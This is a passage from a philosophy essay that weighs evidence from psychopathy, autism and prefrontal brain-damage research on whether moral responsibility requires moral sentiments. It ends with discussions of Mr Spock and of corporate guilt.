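Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men from outside it. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In another, enemy soldiers will find and kill everyone in a bunker unless you kill a crying baby. All three groups answered in much the same way, and all were more willing to kill someone by flipping a switch than by pushing him. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol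 did not rise significantly in the psychopaths, but it did in the other groups. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can judge dilemmas normally without normal emotions, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

The study doesn't establish this. With only 14 psychopaths, it could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person to help others, the psychopaths were 20 to 40 percentage points more willing to do the harm. The researchers also set the threshold for psychopathy at 26, so some of these men would not have counted as psychopaths in a study that used 30.

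Another problem is that the researchers asked participants whether they would do it, not whether it would be right. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both kinds of question. Students with more psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable. This supports the idea that psychopathic traits affect motivation more than judgement. But it also makes the Dutch result harder to interpret, because asking people what they would do should have revealed a difference.

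Cima and colleagues also asked their participants how important it is to keep promises and not to steal, partly to check whether the psychopaths were lying in their answers to the dilemmas. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that the psychopaths were honest, since dishonest participants would also have reason to rate honesty as important.

Dilemmas are a poor test of whether someone understands morality. Many thoughtful people would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others, because they think five deaths are worse than one. A psychopath might give the same answer because killing the man wouldn't bother him. His answer would be unusual but not mistaken, and we would have to ask for his reasons to find out whether he understood what was at stake.

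### The size of the difference

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined the results of 27 samples totalling 4,376 people. Some of the studies used dilemmas, and others used tests based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which ask people what matters most in deciding, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The analysis did not cover the moral/conventional task.

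Overall, psychopathy had a correlation of 0.14 with atypical answers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so it accounts for about 2% of the variation in answers. Among 100 people with above-average psychopathy scores, about 54 would give more atypical answers than average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The true correlation may be smaller, because it was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

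This is good evidence that people with psychopathic traits don't generally give bizarre answers to moral questions. But it is much weaker evidence about clinical psychopaths, because only eight of the samples, with about 340 people in total, were assessed with a version of Hare's checklist. Most of the other participants were students or members of the public who filled in self-report questionnaires, and few of them can have been much like the men in Blair's study.

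An average can also hide differences between kinds of psychopath. Marshall and colleagues describe a study of prisoners in which psychopaths with low anxiety were especially willing to harm someone directly for the greater good. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) found that the four parts of the checklist were related in contrasting ways to decisions about dilemmas, so their effects could partly cancel out in the total score. Marshall and colleagues found little sign of such differences, but they had too few studies to rule them out.

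In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues looked at which considerations people say are relevant to their moral judgements. People with higher psychopathy scores tended to give less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17), as we would expect if they cared less about other people. This doesn't show that they misunderstand harm, because someone can understand a consideration and still give it little weight, as an atheist might with religious purity.

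### Questions about victims

Standard dilemmas may be poorly suited to detecting a deficit. Cardinale and Marsh (2015) argue in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* that people can apply an abstract principle without responding to anyone's distress. When they asked members of the public about causing fear, psychopathic traits did affect the answers.

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopaths judged accidental harms more permissible than other people did. Suppose a cook serves a dish containing nuts to a guest, not knowing that the guest is allergic. The cook meant no harm, so her act might seem wrong mainly because of what happened to the guest. Someone who is unmoved by the guest's suffering may therefore find it easier to say that the cook did nothing wrong. But many philosophers would say the same, because they think people aren't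 to blame for accidents they couldn't have foreseen. A lack of feeling may well explain why the psychopaths judged differently, but their judgements weren't obviously worse.

Asking people what society accepts, as well as what they accept themselves, can help to separate ignorance of society's standards from indifference to them. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an online study in which some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathy is related both to people's personal standards and to their understanding of society's. The view that people high in psychopathy know what is wrong but don't care may therefore be too simple, even for people outside prison.

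### Whether psychopaths lack the emotions

Even if psychopaths make normal moral judgements, this would show that emotion is unnecessary for moral judgement only if they also lacked the relevant emotions. A flat cortisol response doesn't show that they lack them, since a man who stays calm while giving a speech may still feel terrible about having hit his brother.

In 2025, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Sonya McLaren, Stephanie Griffiths and Jarkko Jalava published a review of 66 studies of empathy in people assessed with Hare's checklists. According to Palo Alto University's summary, the studies included 5,711 people and reported 1,672 statistical results, of which only 11% were significant. In studies large enough to detect an effect reliably, 89% of results were null, compared with 81% in smaller studies, which suggests that some of the positive findings were flukes. The reviewers found little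 evidence that psychopaths differ from other people in their capacity for empathy.

Counting results is a crude method. A small study will often miss a modest difference, and 11% is about twice what chance alone would normally produce. More than a third of the studies reported their statistics incompletely, so the review could not include an average effect. Many of the tests asked people to describe their own empathy or to name the emotion on a face. Pathological lying is on the checklist, so psychopaths' descriptions of themselves are unreliable, and a successful fraudster may be excellent at reading faces without caring about his victims. The review gives good reason to doubt that a high score on the checklist means that someone lacks empathy, but it doesn't show that psychopaths care about other people as much as everyone else does.

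Physical responses are harder to fake. In a 1997 experiment that Sackris describes, Blair and colleagues measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, in 18 psychopaths convicted of murder or manslaughter. The men responded less than the comparison group to pictures of crying faces, but normally to threatening pictures, such as a shark's open mouth. In a later review, Blair said psychopathic people's reduced neural response to others' distress appears robust, although studies don't always find it in the same parts of the brain.

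Larsen is much more sceptical about the brain research. In The MIT Press Reader's *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, he says that no reliable evidence links psychopathy to any brain abnormality, although many reviews claim otherwise. Sackris points out that one analysis of brain-imaging studies found reduced activity in psychopaths' amygdalas and a later one did not, even though the two had 16 publications in common. He adds that if psychopaths don't behave differently on moral tasks, what happens in their brains doesn't matter. This seems right about judgement, though a brain difference might still help to explain why psychopaths don't act on their judgements.

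*Legal Responsibility* suggests that some of these findings may be reconciled if psychopaths can register other people's feelings when something directs their attention to them, but don't do so automatically. In one study, people with psychopathic traits were worse than others at recognising emotions in photographs of faces, but performed normally once told to look at the eyes, much as SM did. In another, people counted the dots they could see on a screen that also showed a character who could see a different number. The character's view slowed most people down, but not psychopaths, who apparently didn't take it in.

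If this is right, some psychopaths have a capacity they rarely use without prompting. Their failure to use it, like Jack's insensitivity, is a better excuse for a cruel joke than for a theft that takes months.

These studies measured how people recognise and respond to other people's feelings, which may be important for learning morality but isn't a moral sentiment. None of them measured guilt, remorse or indignation. So even if Blair is right about distress, his findings support a requirement of empathy more directly than they support premise (3).

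### Knowing a rule and appreciating it

Sinnott-Armstrong helped run the sorting experiment in which total psychopathy scores made no difference to performance. But in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, he argues that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them, and the experiment didn't test for appreciation. Courts in many legal systems make the same distinction when they ask whether a defendant could appreciate that his act was wrong, rather than whether he knew it was.

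Sinnott-Armstrong's evidence comes from priming tasks, in which a word such as "murder" appears just before something the participant must respond to. In prisoners with low psychopathy scores, words for moral wrongs automatically triggered negative responses. The effect was much weaker or absent in prisoners with high scores, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things that had nothing to do with morality. Because the effect happens in less than a second, it would be hard to fake. He concludes that psychopaths don't make moral judgements the way other people do. He thinks courts should find them not guilty by reason of insanity and then confine them securely.

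The finding separates moral wrongs from other bad things, but it isn't clear that it is about understanding. Sinnott-Armstrong modelled the task on research into implicit bias, where people who sincerely believe in racial equality may still have automatic negative reactions to some racial groups. We don't normally say that such people fail to understand why discrimination is wrong. If they can understand this despite having the wrong automatic reaction, it is hard to see why lacking the right one should mean that a psychopath doesn't understand moral wrongs. A judge who has tried murder cases for 30 years might also react little to the word "murder" and still understand why murder is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that the judge used to react to the word, but a priming task only measures how people react now.

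Sackris objects to the idea of a specifically moral deficit. He argues that the brain has no separate faculty for moral judgement, only general systems that people also use for other judgements, so nobody could lose moral judgement alone. He adds that if psychopaths' emotions were generally dampened, they should also struggle to choose what to eat or wear.

This doesn't follow. Deafness would ruin a piano tuner's career but barely affect an accountant's, although nobody has a special faculty for tuning pianos. Similarly, someone who doesn't respond to other people's distress could be bad at moral judgement and still make good ordinary choices, such as what to eat. Sackris's case is strong against researchers who look for a "moral circuit" in the brain, but weaker against those who think that psychopaths lack a particular kind of concern for others.

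### Why correct answers don't settle the matter

Marshall and colleagues quote an old remark that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music". Correct answers to moral questions don't necessarily show that a psychopath understands morality, since he could have learned what other people say or want to impress a parole board. A summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits reason abnormally about a wider range of moral matters than adults with such traits do. The researchers suggest that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may be better at making a good impression. Incorrect answers are also hard to interpret, since they can come from low intelligence, carelessness or a wish to provoke the psychologist.

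How much correct answers can show about a psychopath's moral understanding depends on what moral understanding is. On Hills's account, if a psychopath could explain what was wrong in a wide range of unfamiliar cases by pointing to what happened to the victims, that would be strong evidence that he understood, whatever he felt. Most existing tests are much less demanding, since they use only a few simple examples or require only yes-or-no answers. Callahan's account makes emotional engagement part of moral understanding, so no number of correct answers would be enough to show it.

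Courts can't wait for philosophers and psychologists to agree. *Legal Responsibility* proposes that a court should not hold a defendant criminally responsible if there is a reasonable doubt about whether he is capable of moral understanding. The doubt could be philosophical, such as whether understanding requires empathy, or it could be about the evidence. The chapter doesn't treat a diagnosis of psychopathy as enough by itself, so courts would have to assess each defendant. That seems sensible, because a score on the checklist is weak evidence of what someone can feel or understand. But philosophers will probably always disagree about something relevant to responsibility, so if every serious philosophical dispute counts as a reasonable doubt, the proposal could excuse many people who aren't psychopaths.

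## Autism and brain injury as tests of the requirement

Psychopaths are a poor test of premise (3), the claim that moral understanding requires a capacity for moral sentiments, because it is hard to tell how much they understand about morality or how much they feel. Some philosophers have looked instead at people who seem to understand morality well but have unusual emotions, mostly autistic people and people who suffered damage in adulthood to a part of the brain important for emotion.

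### Kennett on morality without empathy

Autistic people often find it difficult to work out what others think and feel. Psychologists used to say that both autistic people and psychopaths lack empathy, yet autistic people don't seem to be amoral. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, Kennett (2002) inferred from this that a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral.

Kennett thinks autistic people without intellectual disabilities become moral agents through "reverence for reason". They work out principles for themselves and feel bound by them, much as Kant thought people should. *Caring and Empathy* (Driver, 2010) quotes Kennett as saying that they may struggle to discover other people's interests but can realise that those interests are "reason-giving in the same way as one's own", something the idealised psychopath can't realise.

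Kennett takes her examples from autistic people's descriptions of their own lives. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist, told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she had built a mental library of videotapes of people's behaviour, which she replayed to predict what someone would do. Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, once met someone who was sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that something would help, but had to work out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett thinks Sinclair saw the distress as a reason to act and wanted to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be.

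Grandin's library is weak evidence of moral understanding, because a poker player could use a similar one to win money. Sinclair is a better example, but Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, points out that Kennett has to guess at Sinclair's motive. Sinclair may have acted from duty, but may also have wanted to do what people normally do, or have been upset by the tears and wanted to comfort the person. Michael Slote, whom Driver is answering, suspects that the autistic people Kennett describes mostly wanted to fit in or to please others. That seems uncharitable to Sinclair, who was unsure how to help but apparently had no doubts about helping. Bollard's suggestion about the tears is harder for Kennett to dismiss, because being upset by someone's grief is the sort of response that autistic people supposedly lack.

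### McGeer's reply

McGeer (2008), in *Varieties of moral agency*, explains differently why autistic people care about rules. According to Driver, McGeer agrees that they can be moral agents without empathy but thinks that other feelings motivate them, especially a strong desire for order. She suggests that human morality draws on three kinds of concern: compassion for other people, concern about one's place in society, and concern about one's place in the universe. Someone with little of the first could still have plenty of the others. If so, the moral agency of autistic people is not evidence that reason alone is enough for moral agency.

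A desire for order seems too broad to explain moral understanding. A man who is as upset by a crooked picture as by a theft may never steal, but he hasn't grasped what is wrong with stealing. McGeer's explanation works better if the desire is for a fair or decent order, in which people keep promises and wait their turn. But someone with this desire will presumably be indignant when others jump the queue and ashamed when he does it himself. Bollard notes that autistic people often care a great deal about whether others follow the rules. Such indignation and shame are moral sentiments, so McGeer's autistic agents would meet Russell's condition of moral sense even if they had no empathy.

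Driver thinks moral agents have to care about doing the right thing but don't have to share other people's feelings. She thinks autistic people care in the right way but lack information. Her view is still sentimentalist because it requires agents to care, but it doesn't require guilt as part of caring.

Driver also reports a puzzle from Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith, made up of four claims that can't all be true:

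1. Empathy is the only source of morality.
2. People without empathy should have no morality.
3. Autistic people lack empathy.
4. Autistic people have a sense of morality.

Kennett rejects the first claim, and McGeer rejects the first two. Neither challenges the third, which now looks the weakest of the four.

### Whether autistic people lack empathy

Bollard argues that autistic people have trouble working out what someone feels (cognitive empathy), but that their ability to respond with a fitting emotion (affective empathy) is largely intact.

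In one experiment, Marian Sigman and colleagues asked parents to pretend to hurt themselves with a toy hammer while playing with their children. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but those who did notice responded emotionally and comforted the parent as often as other children did. In a study by Isabel Dziobek and colleagues, autistic participants were worse at inferring what people in photographs felt, but once they were told, they reacted as strongly as the other participants.

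People can care about others' feelings and still fail to understand them in everyday life, as the case of a boy called Jerry illustrates. When he was 14, he disappeared during a family trip, and his parents spent the day searching for him. He had walked ten miles back to the hotel and hadn't realised that anyone would worry. That doesn't mean he didn't care whether they worried. Bollard borrows Sinclair's description of the problem as "not understanding rather than not caring".

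Later research suggests that some autistic people respond less to others' feelings, but autism itself may not be the reason. Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. A man with alexithymia may notice that his stomach is tight after an argument but be unable to say whether he is angry, guilty or ill. A 2019 meta-analysis by Emma Kinnaird and colleagues found alexithymia in about half of autistic people and about 5% of others. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned the brains of autistic and non-autistic people while someone close to them received painful shocks. Participants with more alexithymia had a weaker response in the anterior insula, a region that is also active when people feel pain themselves. After accounting for alexithymia, the researchers found no difference between the autistic and non-autistic participants.

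This undermines Kennett's comparison. If most autistic people have affective empathy and psychopaths don't, a lack of affective empathy could explain why psychopaths are amoral after all. It is doubtful that psychopaths lack empathy, which is another problem for the comparison. In *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency*, Nelkin also distinguishes kinds of empathy to explain why many autistic people can be accountable when psychopaths may not be.

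Kennett could reply by restricting her argument to autistic people who also have alexithymia. A 2015 study by Rebecca Brewer and colleagues gives her some support. They asked people how acceptable it would be to say things that might frighten or anger someone, and which emotion each statement would cause. Alexithymia was associated with different judgements among non-autistic people but not among autistic people, and they concluded that the autistic participants weren't basing their judgements on emotional information. That is roughly what Kennett would expect of people who reason from principles. But people with alexithymia may still have emotions they can't name, and the study doesn't show how the participants first learned that frightening someone is wrong.

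Even if Kennett is right about empathy, she hasn't given a counterexample to premise (3), because someone without empathy could still feel guilty about breaking a promise. Her argument is a bigger threat to philosophers such as Shoemaker, who think accountability requires empathy itself.

### Elliot

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had been a good husband and a successful businessman until he developed a brain tumour in his thirties. Surgeons removed the tumour along with frontal lobe tissue it had damaged.

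Elliot's intelligence, memory and language remained excellent, but he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. He lost his job, put his savings into a bad business venture, and divorced twice. He described all of this calmly, and told Damasio that subjects that had once stirred strong emotions in him no longer did.

Yet he did well on tests of social and moral reasoning. He could suggest ways out of an awkward situation and predict what would happen next. On Kohlberg's dilemma about the stolen drug, he gave reasons as sophisticated as those of most healthy adults. At the end of one session, after listing many possible actions, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

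Elliot kept his moral knowledge after losing much of his feeling, which seems to support Kennett's view, but studies of larger groups complicate this. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list moral judgement among the abilities that brain damage like Elliot's impairs, along with empathy, decision-making and recognising emotions. Patients with this damage are more willing than other people to approve of harming one person to help many. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* adds that healthy people who sweat more in response to such dilemmas are less likely to endorse the harm, whereas the patients endorse it without any such reaction beforehand.

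Approving of harm for the greater good needn't be a mistake, but the patients' judgements of failed attempts to do harm are harder to defend. In one such attempt, a woman might stir sugar into a colleague's coffee, thinking it is poison. In *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010), Liane Young and colleagues asked nine people with adult-onset damage about failed attempts, including attempted murder. They judged these attempts more permissible than the comparison groups did. So they had lost some of their moral understanding, or at least could not always use it. They seem to have had particular trouble condemning someone for what she intended when nobody got hurt.

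### Damage in childhood and damage in adulthood

Patients like Elliot had decades of normal emotional life before their injuries. Researchers at the University of Iowa have compared them with people who injured the same part of the brain in childhood, and *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* discusses two of the childhood cases. One was a woman who was run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other was a man who had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with well-behaved siblings.

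The woman seemed to have recovered within days, but by age three she hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family, lied constantly and attacked people. The man ran up large debts, committed petty thefts and occasionally assaulted someone. Neither expressed any guilt. In their early twenties, both approached moral dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. People with adult-onset damage, by contrast, can usually still state the relevant social facts and moral rules. They rarely steal or assault anyone, and they often harm themselves more than anyone else.

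Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues tested a larger group in 2014. *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer* (Ulu, 2014) explains that eight people had damage to this region by the age of 16. The researchers compared them with nine people who had early damage elsewhere in the brain, six with adult-onset damage to the same region, and 12 healthy people. Everyone answered yes-or-no questions about 50 scenarios. Some scenarios, such as whether to lie on a tax return or kill an annoying boss, set self-interest against an obvious moral rule.

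The early group approved of significantly more of these selfish acts than any other group. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014), people injured before the age of five approved of the most, and people injured in adulthood rejected nearly all of them, as healthy people did. The researchers suggest that this part of the brain helps children learn from how others react. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child cry, hears her teacher's disapproval, and comes to dislike the thought of grabbing. A later injury doesn't erase that dislike.

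If that is right, emotion may be needed to acquire moral understanding but less needed to keep it. A cook who loses her sense of smell at 50 still knows that dill goes with fish, though she may misjudge an ingredient she has never used before. Someone born without a sense of smell would have to learn this from other people and might never see the point of it. Similarly, adults with late damage reject familiar wrongs such as cheating on taxes but give odd answers about failed murders and crying babies. The contrast fits a developmental requirement, which would count an agent as morally competent if it had moral emotions while learning.

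The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The 2014 study included only eight people with early damage and six with late damage, and the outcome of early damage varies. In *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex*, Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues (2009) examined all seven patients on their register whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged by about age five. Six had severe social impairments, and none of the three adults could live independently. But the seventh, a nine-year-old girl, functioned well at school and seemed almost normal, although she had lost more of the right ventromedial region than any of the others. Three of the severely impaired patients had no visible damage to that region, only to other parts of the prefrontal cortex.

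It is also unclear whether the early patients failed to learn *because* they lacked emotion. The woman injured at 15 months did badly on a card-sorting test that required discovering a rule from feedback, and both patients did badly on a puzzle that required planning. Neither test has anything to do with other people. Someone who learns poorly from experience in general will also learn less about morality, regardless of her emotions.

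The early patients in the 2014 study also had some grasp of morality. They usually approved of breaking a rule to protect others, such as lying to save people from physical harm. The researchers took this to show that the patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own interests. An ordinary selfish person does the same, and we don't usually say that he lacks moral understanding.

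### Roskies on judgement without motivation

Adina Roskies used patients like Elliot to argue about motivational internalism, a view many philosophers accept. It holds that anyone who judges an act wrong must be at least somewhat motivated not to do it. On this view, someone who says "I ought to visit my mother" but feels no inclination to go doesn't really believe what she says.

In 2003, Roskies argued that people with adult-onset ventromedial damage are real counterexamples. She thinks they make sincere moral judgements, because they use moral words correctly and reason normally about what people should do. But they don't act on these judgements, and they lack the skin-conductance response that people normally have to emotionally charged pictures. Roskies concluded that the injury had disconnected their moral judgements from motivation.

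If she is right, people can recognise moral considerations without feeling anything, and emotion matters for responding to them. This would count against premise (3), but it wouldn't necessarily make the patients accountable, since moral competence includes responding as well as recognising.

One objection is that the patients don't make genuine moral judgements, and only mean that other people call something wrong when they call it wrong themselves. Philosophers often say this about psychopaths, but it is much less plausible for these patients. Elliot presumably meant what everyone else means by "wrong" before his operation, and it would be strange if removing a tumour had changed what he meant by that word and no other. Wonderly reports that Roskies later rejected the objection even for psychopaths, arguing that impaired moral concepts can still be moral concepts.

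In *Internalism and the evidence from psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, Kennett and Fine (2008) raise a more serious objection, that the patients may not lack moral motivation at all. A skin-conductance test measures arousal, and people can be motivated without being aroused, as most of us are when we pay a bill. The patients' conduct doesn't show a lack of moral motivation either. They make disastrous decisions about money and work, but if they were indifferent to morality, we would expect more of them to steal.

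Kennett and Fine also distinguish judging what someone in a story should do from judging what I should do now. The laboratory tests are mostly about stories. Elliot's remark that he still wouldn't know what to do suggests he could list the considerations without reaching a verdict of his own. If he never concludes "I ought to do this", his failure to act isn't a case of judgement without motivation.

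Internalists can also adopt a weaker view. Michael Smith holds that a moral judgement motivates people only insofar as they are practically rational. Someone who can't decide how to sort his documents is clearly not being practically rational, so Smith can accept everything Roskies says about him. Wonderly observes that much of the dispute depends on finding a way to test for moral judgement without already assuming whether it motivates, and nobody seems to have found one.

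### The emotions that remain

Nobody in either group lacks emotion altogether. Many autistic people feel guilt and compassion, some very strongly. People with adult-onset prefrontal damage have duller emotions overall, but *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* notes that they also have outbursts, often when frustrated. The Iowa researchers had the impression that these patients feel more guilt than people with early damage do, though nobody had measured it. Similarly, the patient SM turned out to be capable of fear. People with weak or unusual moral sentiments are not counterexamples to a requirement that rules out only agents with none.

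The two adults injured in infancy come closest to lacking moral sentiments, since neither ever expressed guilt. But they behaved badly and reasoned poorly about morality, so if anything they support premise (3). Their offences were also impulsive and their attempts to hide them almost childlike, whereas the lodger disguised his withdrawals for months. A better test would be someone who had never felt any moral sentiment but could plan as well as the lodger and had all other abilities intact.

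## Weaker requirements and the exceptions they allow

Nobody has found a person who has never felt a moral sentiment but has every other ability intact. Philosophers can still ask whether such a person would be responsible, and the answer depends on exactly how they state the emotional requirement.

The strong requirement holds that no agent incapable of moral sentiments can be fully responsible for what it does. It covers every kind of agent, human or not. It concerns what the agent is able to feel when it acts, so having had the ability years ago doesn't count. It asks for emotions that the agent actually feels. And it denies full responsibility to an agent without them, but doesn't settle whether such an agent has any responsibility at all. Four weaker requirements each change or clarify one of these points:

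- On the degree view, an agent without moral sentiments is less responsible than other agents, but still responsible.
- On the developmental view, an agent needs moral sentiments to learn morality, but not to apply it afterwards.
- On the substitution view, human beings normally need moral sentiments, but some other capacity could do the same work.
- On the functional view, an agent needs a state that works the way guilt does, but it needn't feel anything.

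Philosophers have published versions of the degree view, and of the functional view as it applies to corporations. The developmental and substitution views are reconstructions that turn claims about how people learn morality, or about fictional characters, into conditions on responsibility. Attributionists need none of these exceptions, because they reject the requirement altogether.

### Less responsible, but not exempt

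Strawson exempted people wholly lacking in moral sense, whereas Russell thinks that Jack, who has no moral sentiments, is partly responsible. Ramplin and Ayob, in *Moral responsibility in psychopathy*, describe a similar disagreement about psychopaths. On what they call the exempting view, psychopaths cannot function as moral agents. On the mitigating view, their understanding of morality is impaired, but not seriously enough to excuse them completely.

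Patricia Greenspan defended a view of the second kind in *Responsible Psychopaths* (2003). She treated responsibility as a matter of degree that depends more on whether psychopaths can control their behaviour than on whether they have moral knowledge. In *Holding Psychopaths Responsible*, she argues that they seem to understand that what they do is wrong, even if they have learned this by "rote" and feel little about it. She thinks it is debatable whether understanding a moral reason implies being motivated to act on it.

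Greenspan returned to the subject in 2016 with the case of a young man who was once diagnosed with psychopathy but isn't impulsive. He lacks empathy and the related moral emotions, and he refuses to acknowledge any specifically moral reasons. But he has learned to follow moral rules, essentially because it is in his interest. Greenspan thinks it is reasonable to hold him morally responsible if he breaks one. More typical psychopaths are less blameworthy, in her view, because they are impulsive and find it hard to learn other ways of controlling themselves.

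The lodger is very like this young man, so Greenspan's account seems to leave him with little excuse. On her view, the difficulty of managing without moral emotions reduces a psychopath's blameworthiness, and someone who has overcome the difficulty loses the excuse. We treat other disabilities this way. A driver who has lost an arm may park badly while he gets used to an adapted car, and other people should be patient with him, but ten years later they can expect him to park as well as anyone.

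But the young man's method works only when breaking a rule would be bad for him. Brink and Nelkin would say that his prudence does little to show that he could have responded to his victim's interests. Greenspan's account is therefore most convincing if blame requires only that the wrongdoer could have avoided the act for some reason or other. That may be enough for a court, but the landlady demands that the lodger leave her money alone out of regard for her. He and the young man may both be unable to act from such regard.

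By 2016 Greenspan also no longer treated responsibility as a matter of degree, though she thought that blameworthiness and the freedom to do otherwise both come in degrees. She concluded that people can reasonably blame a typical psychopath even when he may have lacked the freedom to do otherwise. Brink and Nelkin would presumably call this unfair. Greenspan's change of view makes little practical difference for Jack, since he deserves less blame than other people whether he is only partly responsible or is fully responsible but less blameworthy.

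### Learning with feeling and acting without it

The developmental view draws on the brain-injury studies, which suggest that people whose prefrontal cortex is damaged in adulthood keep much of the moral knowledge that people injured in infancy may never acquire. Suppose a headteacher has a stroke at 55 and can no longer feel guilt, indignation or any other moral sentiment. She can still explain to a pupil why cheating is unfair, and can still stop herself from doing what she thinks is wrong. A year later she takes £2,000 from the school-trip fund. The strong requirement implies that she isn't fully responsible, which is hard to believe, because she learned decades ago why stealing is wrong and hasn't forgotten.

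The headteacher is an exception because she has already learned what she needs to know through feeling. But this reason may undermine the developmental view itself. If surgeons could copy her moral knowledge and habits into Jack without any of her feelings, he would recognise the same wrongs and resist the same temptations as she does. Yet on the developmental view, only she would be fully responsible. Fischer and Ravizza could defend the difference, because they think people must come to own their dispositions through a suitable history. Anyone who rejects that idea should say that Jack is as responsible as she is. Having once felt guilt would then be good evidence that someone understands morality, but not a condition of being responsible.

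It is also unclear how much her old lessons would help her. The patients who were unusually willing to judge attempted murder permissible had all been injured as adults, so knowledge acquired through feeling may be less reliable once the feeling has gone. The headteacher might be fully responsible for stealing from the trip fund but less so for a decision unlike any she had faced before.

Brink points to another possible excuse, a loss of self-control after prefrontal damage in adulthood. His example is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived when an explosion drove an iron bar through his skull. On the account Brink follows, Gage had an "iron will" before the accident but afterwards had considerable trouble doing what he thought he should. In a reply to a reader of *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong says that Gage was less abnormal than people claim.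 If the stroke damaged the headteacher's self-control in this way, she may have an excuse, but someone racked with guilt could have the same one.

Her family might even doubt that she is the person who learned those lessons. Glover notes in *Psychiatric Disorder and the Reactive Attitudes* that people close to someone with dementia sometimes say things like "He isn't the man I married". Philosophers who think that personal identity depends on psychological continuity may take such remarks more literally than those who think it depends on physical continuity. But if only the headteacher's present understanding matters, her responsibility for the theft doesn't depend on whether she is the same person who first learned that stealing is wrong.

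### Mr Spock

Wallace's example of a responsible agent who can't blame anyone is Mr Spock, the half-alien science officer in *Star Trek*. In the series, Spock has emotions but mostly suppresses them, so for the argument to work, we have to imagine a simpler Spock who is incapable of guilt and resentment but reliably grasps moral reasons and acts on them.

Wallace doesn't need to treat Spock as an exception, because his account of being responsible doesn't require emotion. The substitution view is closer to Russell's position. On this view, humans who lost their moral sentiments would notice less and have fewer motives to behave well, but Spock, who is built differently, could do by reasoning or careful attention what humans do by feeling.

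In a footnote, Russell calls it significant that Spock is fictional. He doesn't explain why, but he may mean that a scriptwriter can make Spock wise by giving him wise lines. A novelist can likewise write about a mathematician who does something impossible, such as trisecting any angle with a straightedge and compass. Spock's writers also had feelings, so his good judgement may be theirs.

All this makes Spock poor evidence that anyone could understand morality without feeling. But the substitution view is only that such an agent would be responsible if it existed, so someone can hold the view without believing that one does. If Russell accepted this about a real Spock, he would have to say that human beings need moral sentiments to be responsible, but that other agents might not.

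Levy's work suggests that even a real Spock might not be fully blameworthy. Levy argues that someone might learn what morality requires without properly appreciating what it means to cause harm or distress. If that person then harms someone, the violation is of a "lower grade" than a similar act by a normal person. So even if Spock knew that he mustn't break a colleague's arm, he might deserve less blame for breaking it than a human officer would.

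Whether this applies to Spock depends on what proper appreciation involves. Levy also argues that harming people is especially serious because they have plans for their lives, and Spock could presumably understand plans very well. He could know that his colleague is a violinist who has a concert in a week and has been practising for it since she was a girl. If appreciating harm also requires sharing some of her distress, Spock doesn't appreciate it, but a human officer who has grown used to injuries might not either.

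Anyone who holds the substitution view needs to say what a substitute for feeling must do. Russell's case for moral sense suggests that the agent must notice moral considerations without prompting, treat them as reasons, act on them even when nobody will punish it for ignoring them, and learn from its mistakes. An agent that did all this without feeling would be a principled exception to the requirement for moral emotions. If we can't say what Spock does instead of feeling, we may be confident that he is responsible mainly because we like him as a character.

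### Guilt without feeling

The functional view in one way requires more than the substitution view. Suppose Spock nearly always saw what was right, and recorded his rare lapses with no inclination to apologise or make amends. He might have a good substitute for feeling when deciding what to do, but he would have nothing like guilt.

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that some corporations have something like guilt. They start with beliefs, desires and intentions, which they describe by their functions. They argue that only these functions matter for rational agency, and then try to show that a corporation can have states with the same functions.

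Björnsson and Hess imagine Acme, a company that makes industrial chemicals. Acme aims to make a profit and to be environmentally responsible, but profit comes first. When its directors vote on a new product, they are supposed to reason from Acme's aims, whatever their own may be. A director who cares passionately about rivers might therefore vote for a cheaper, dirtier process. Björnsson and Hess conclude that the resulting policy belongs to Acme, and could even if none of Acme's members shared it.

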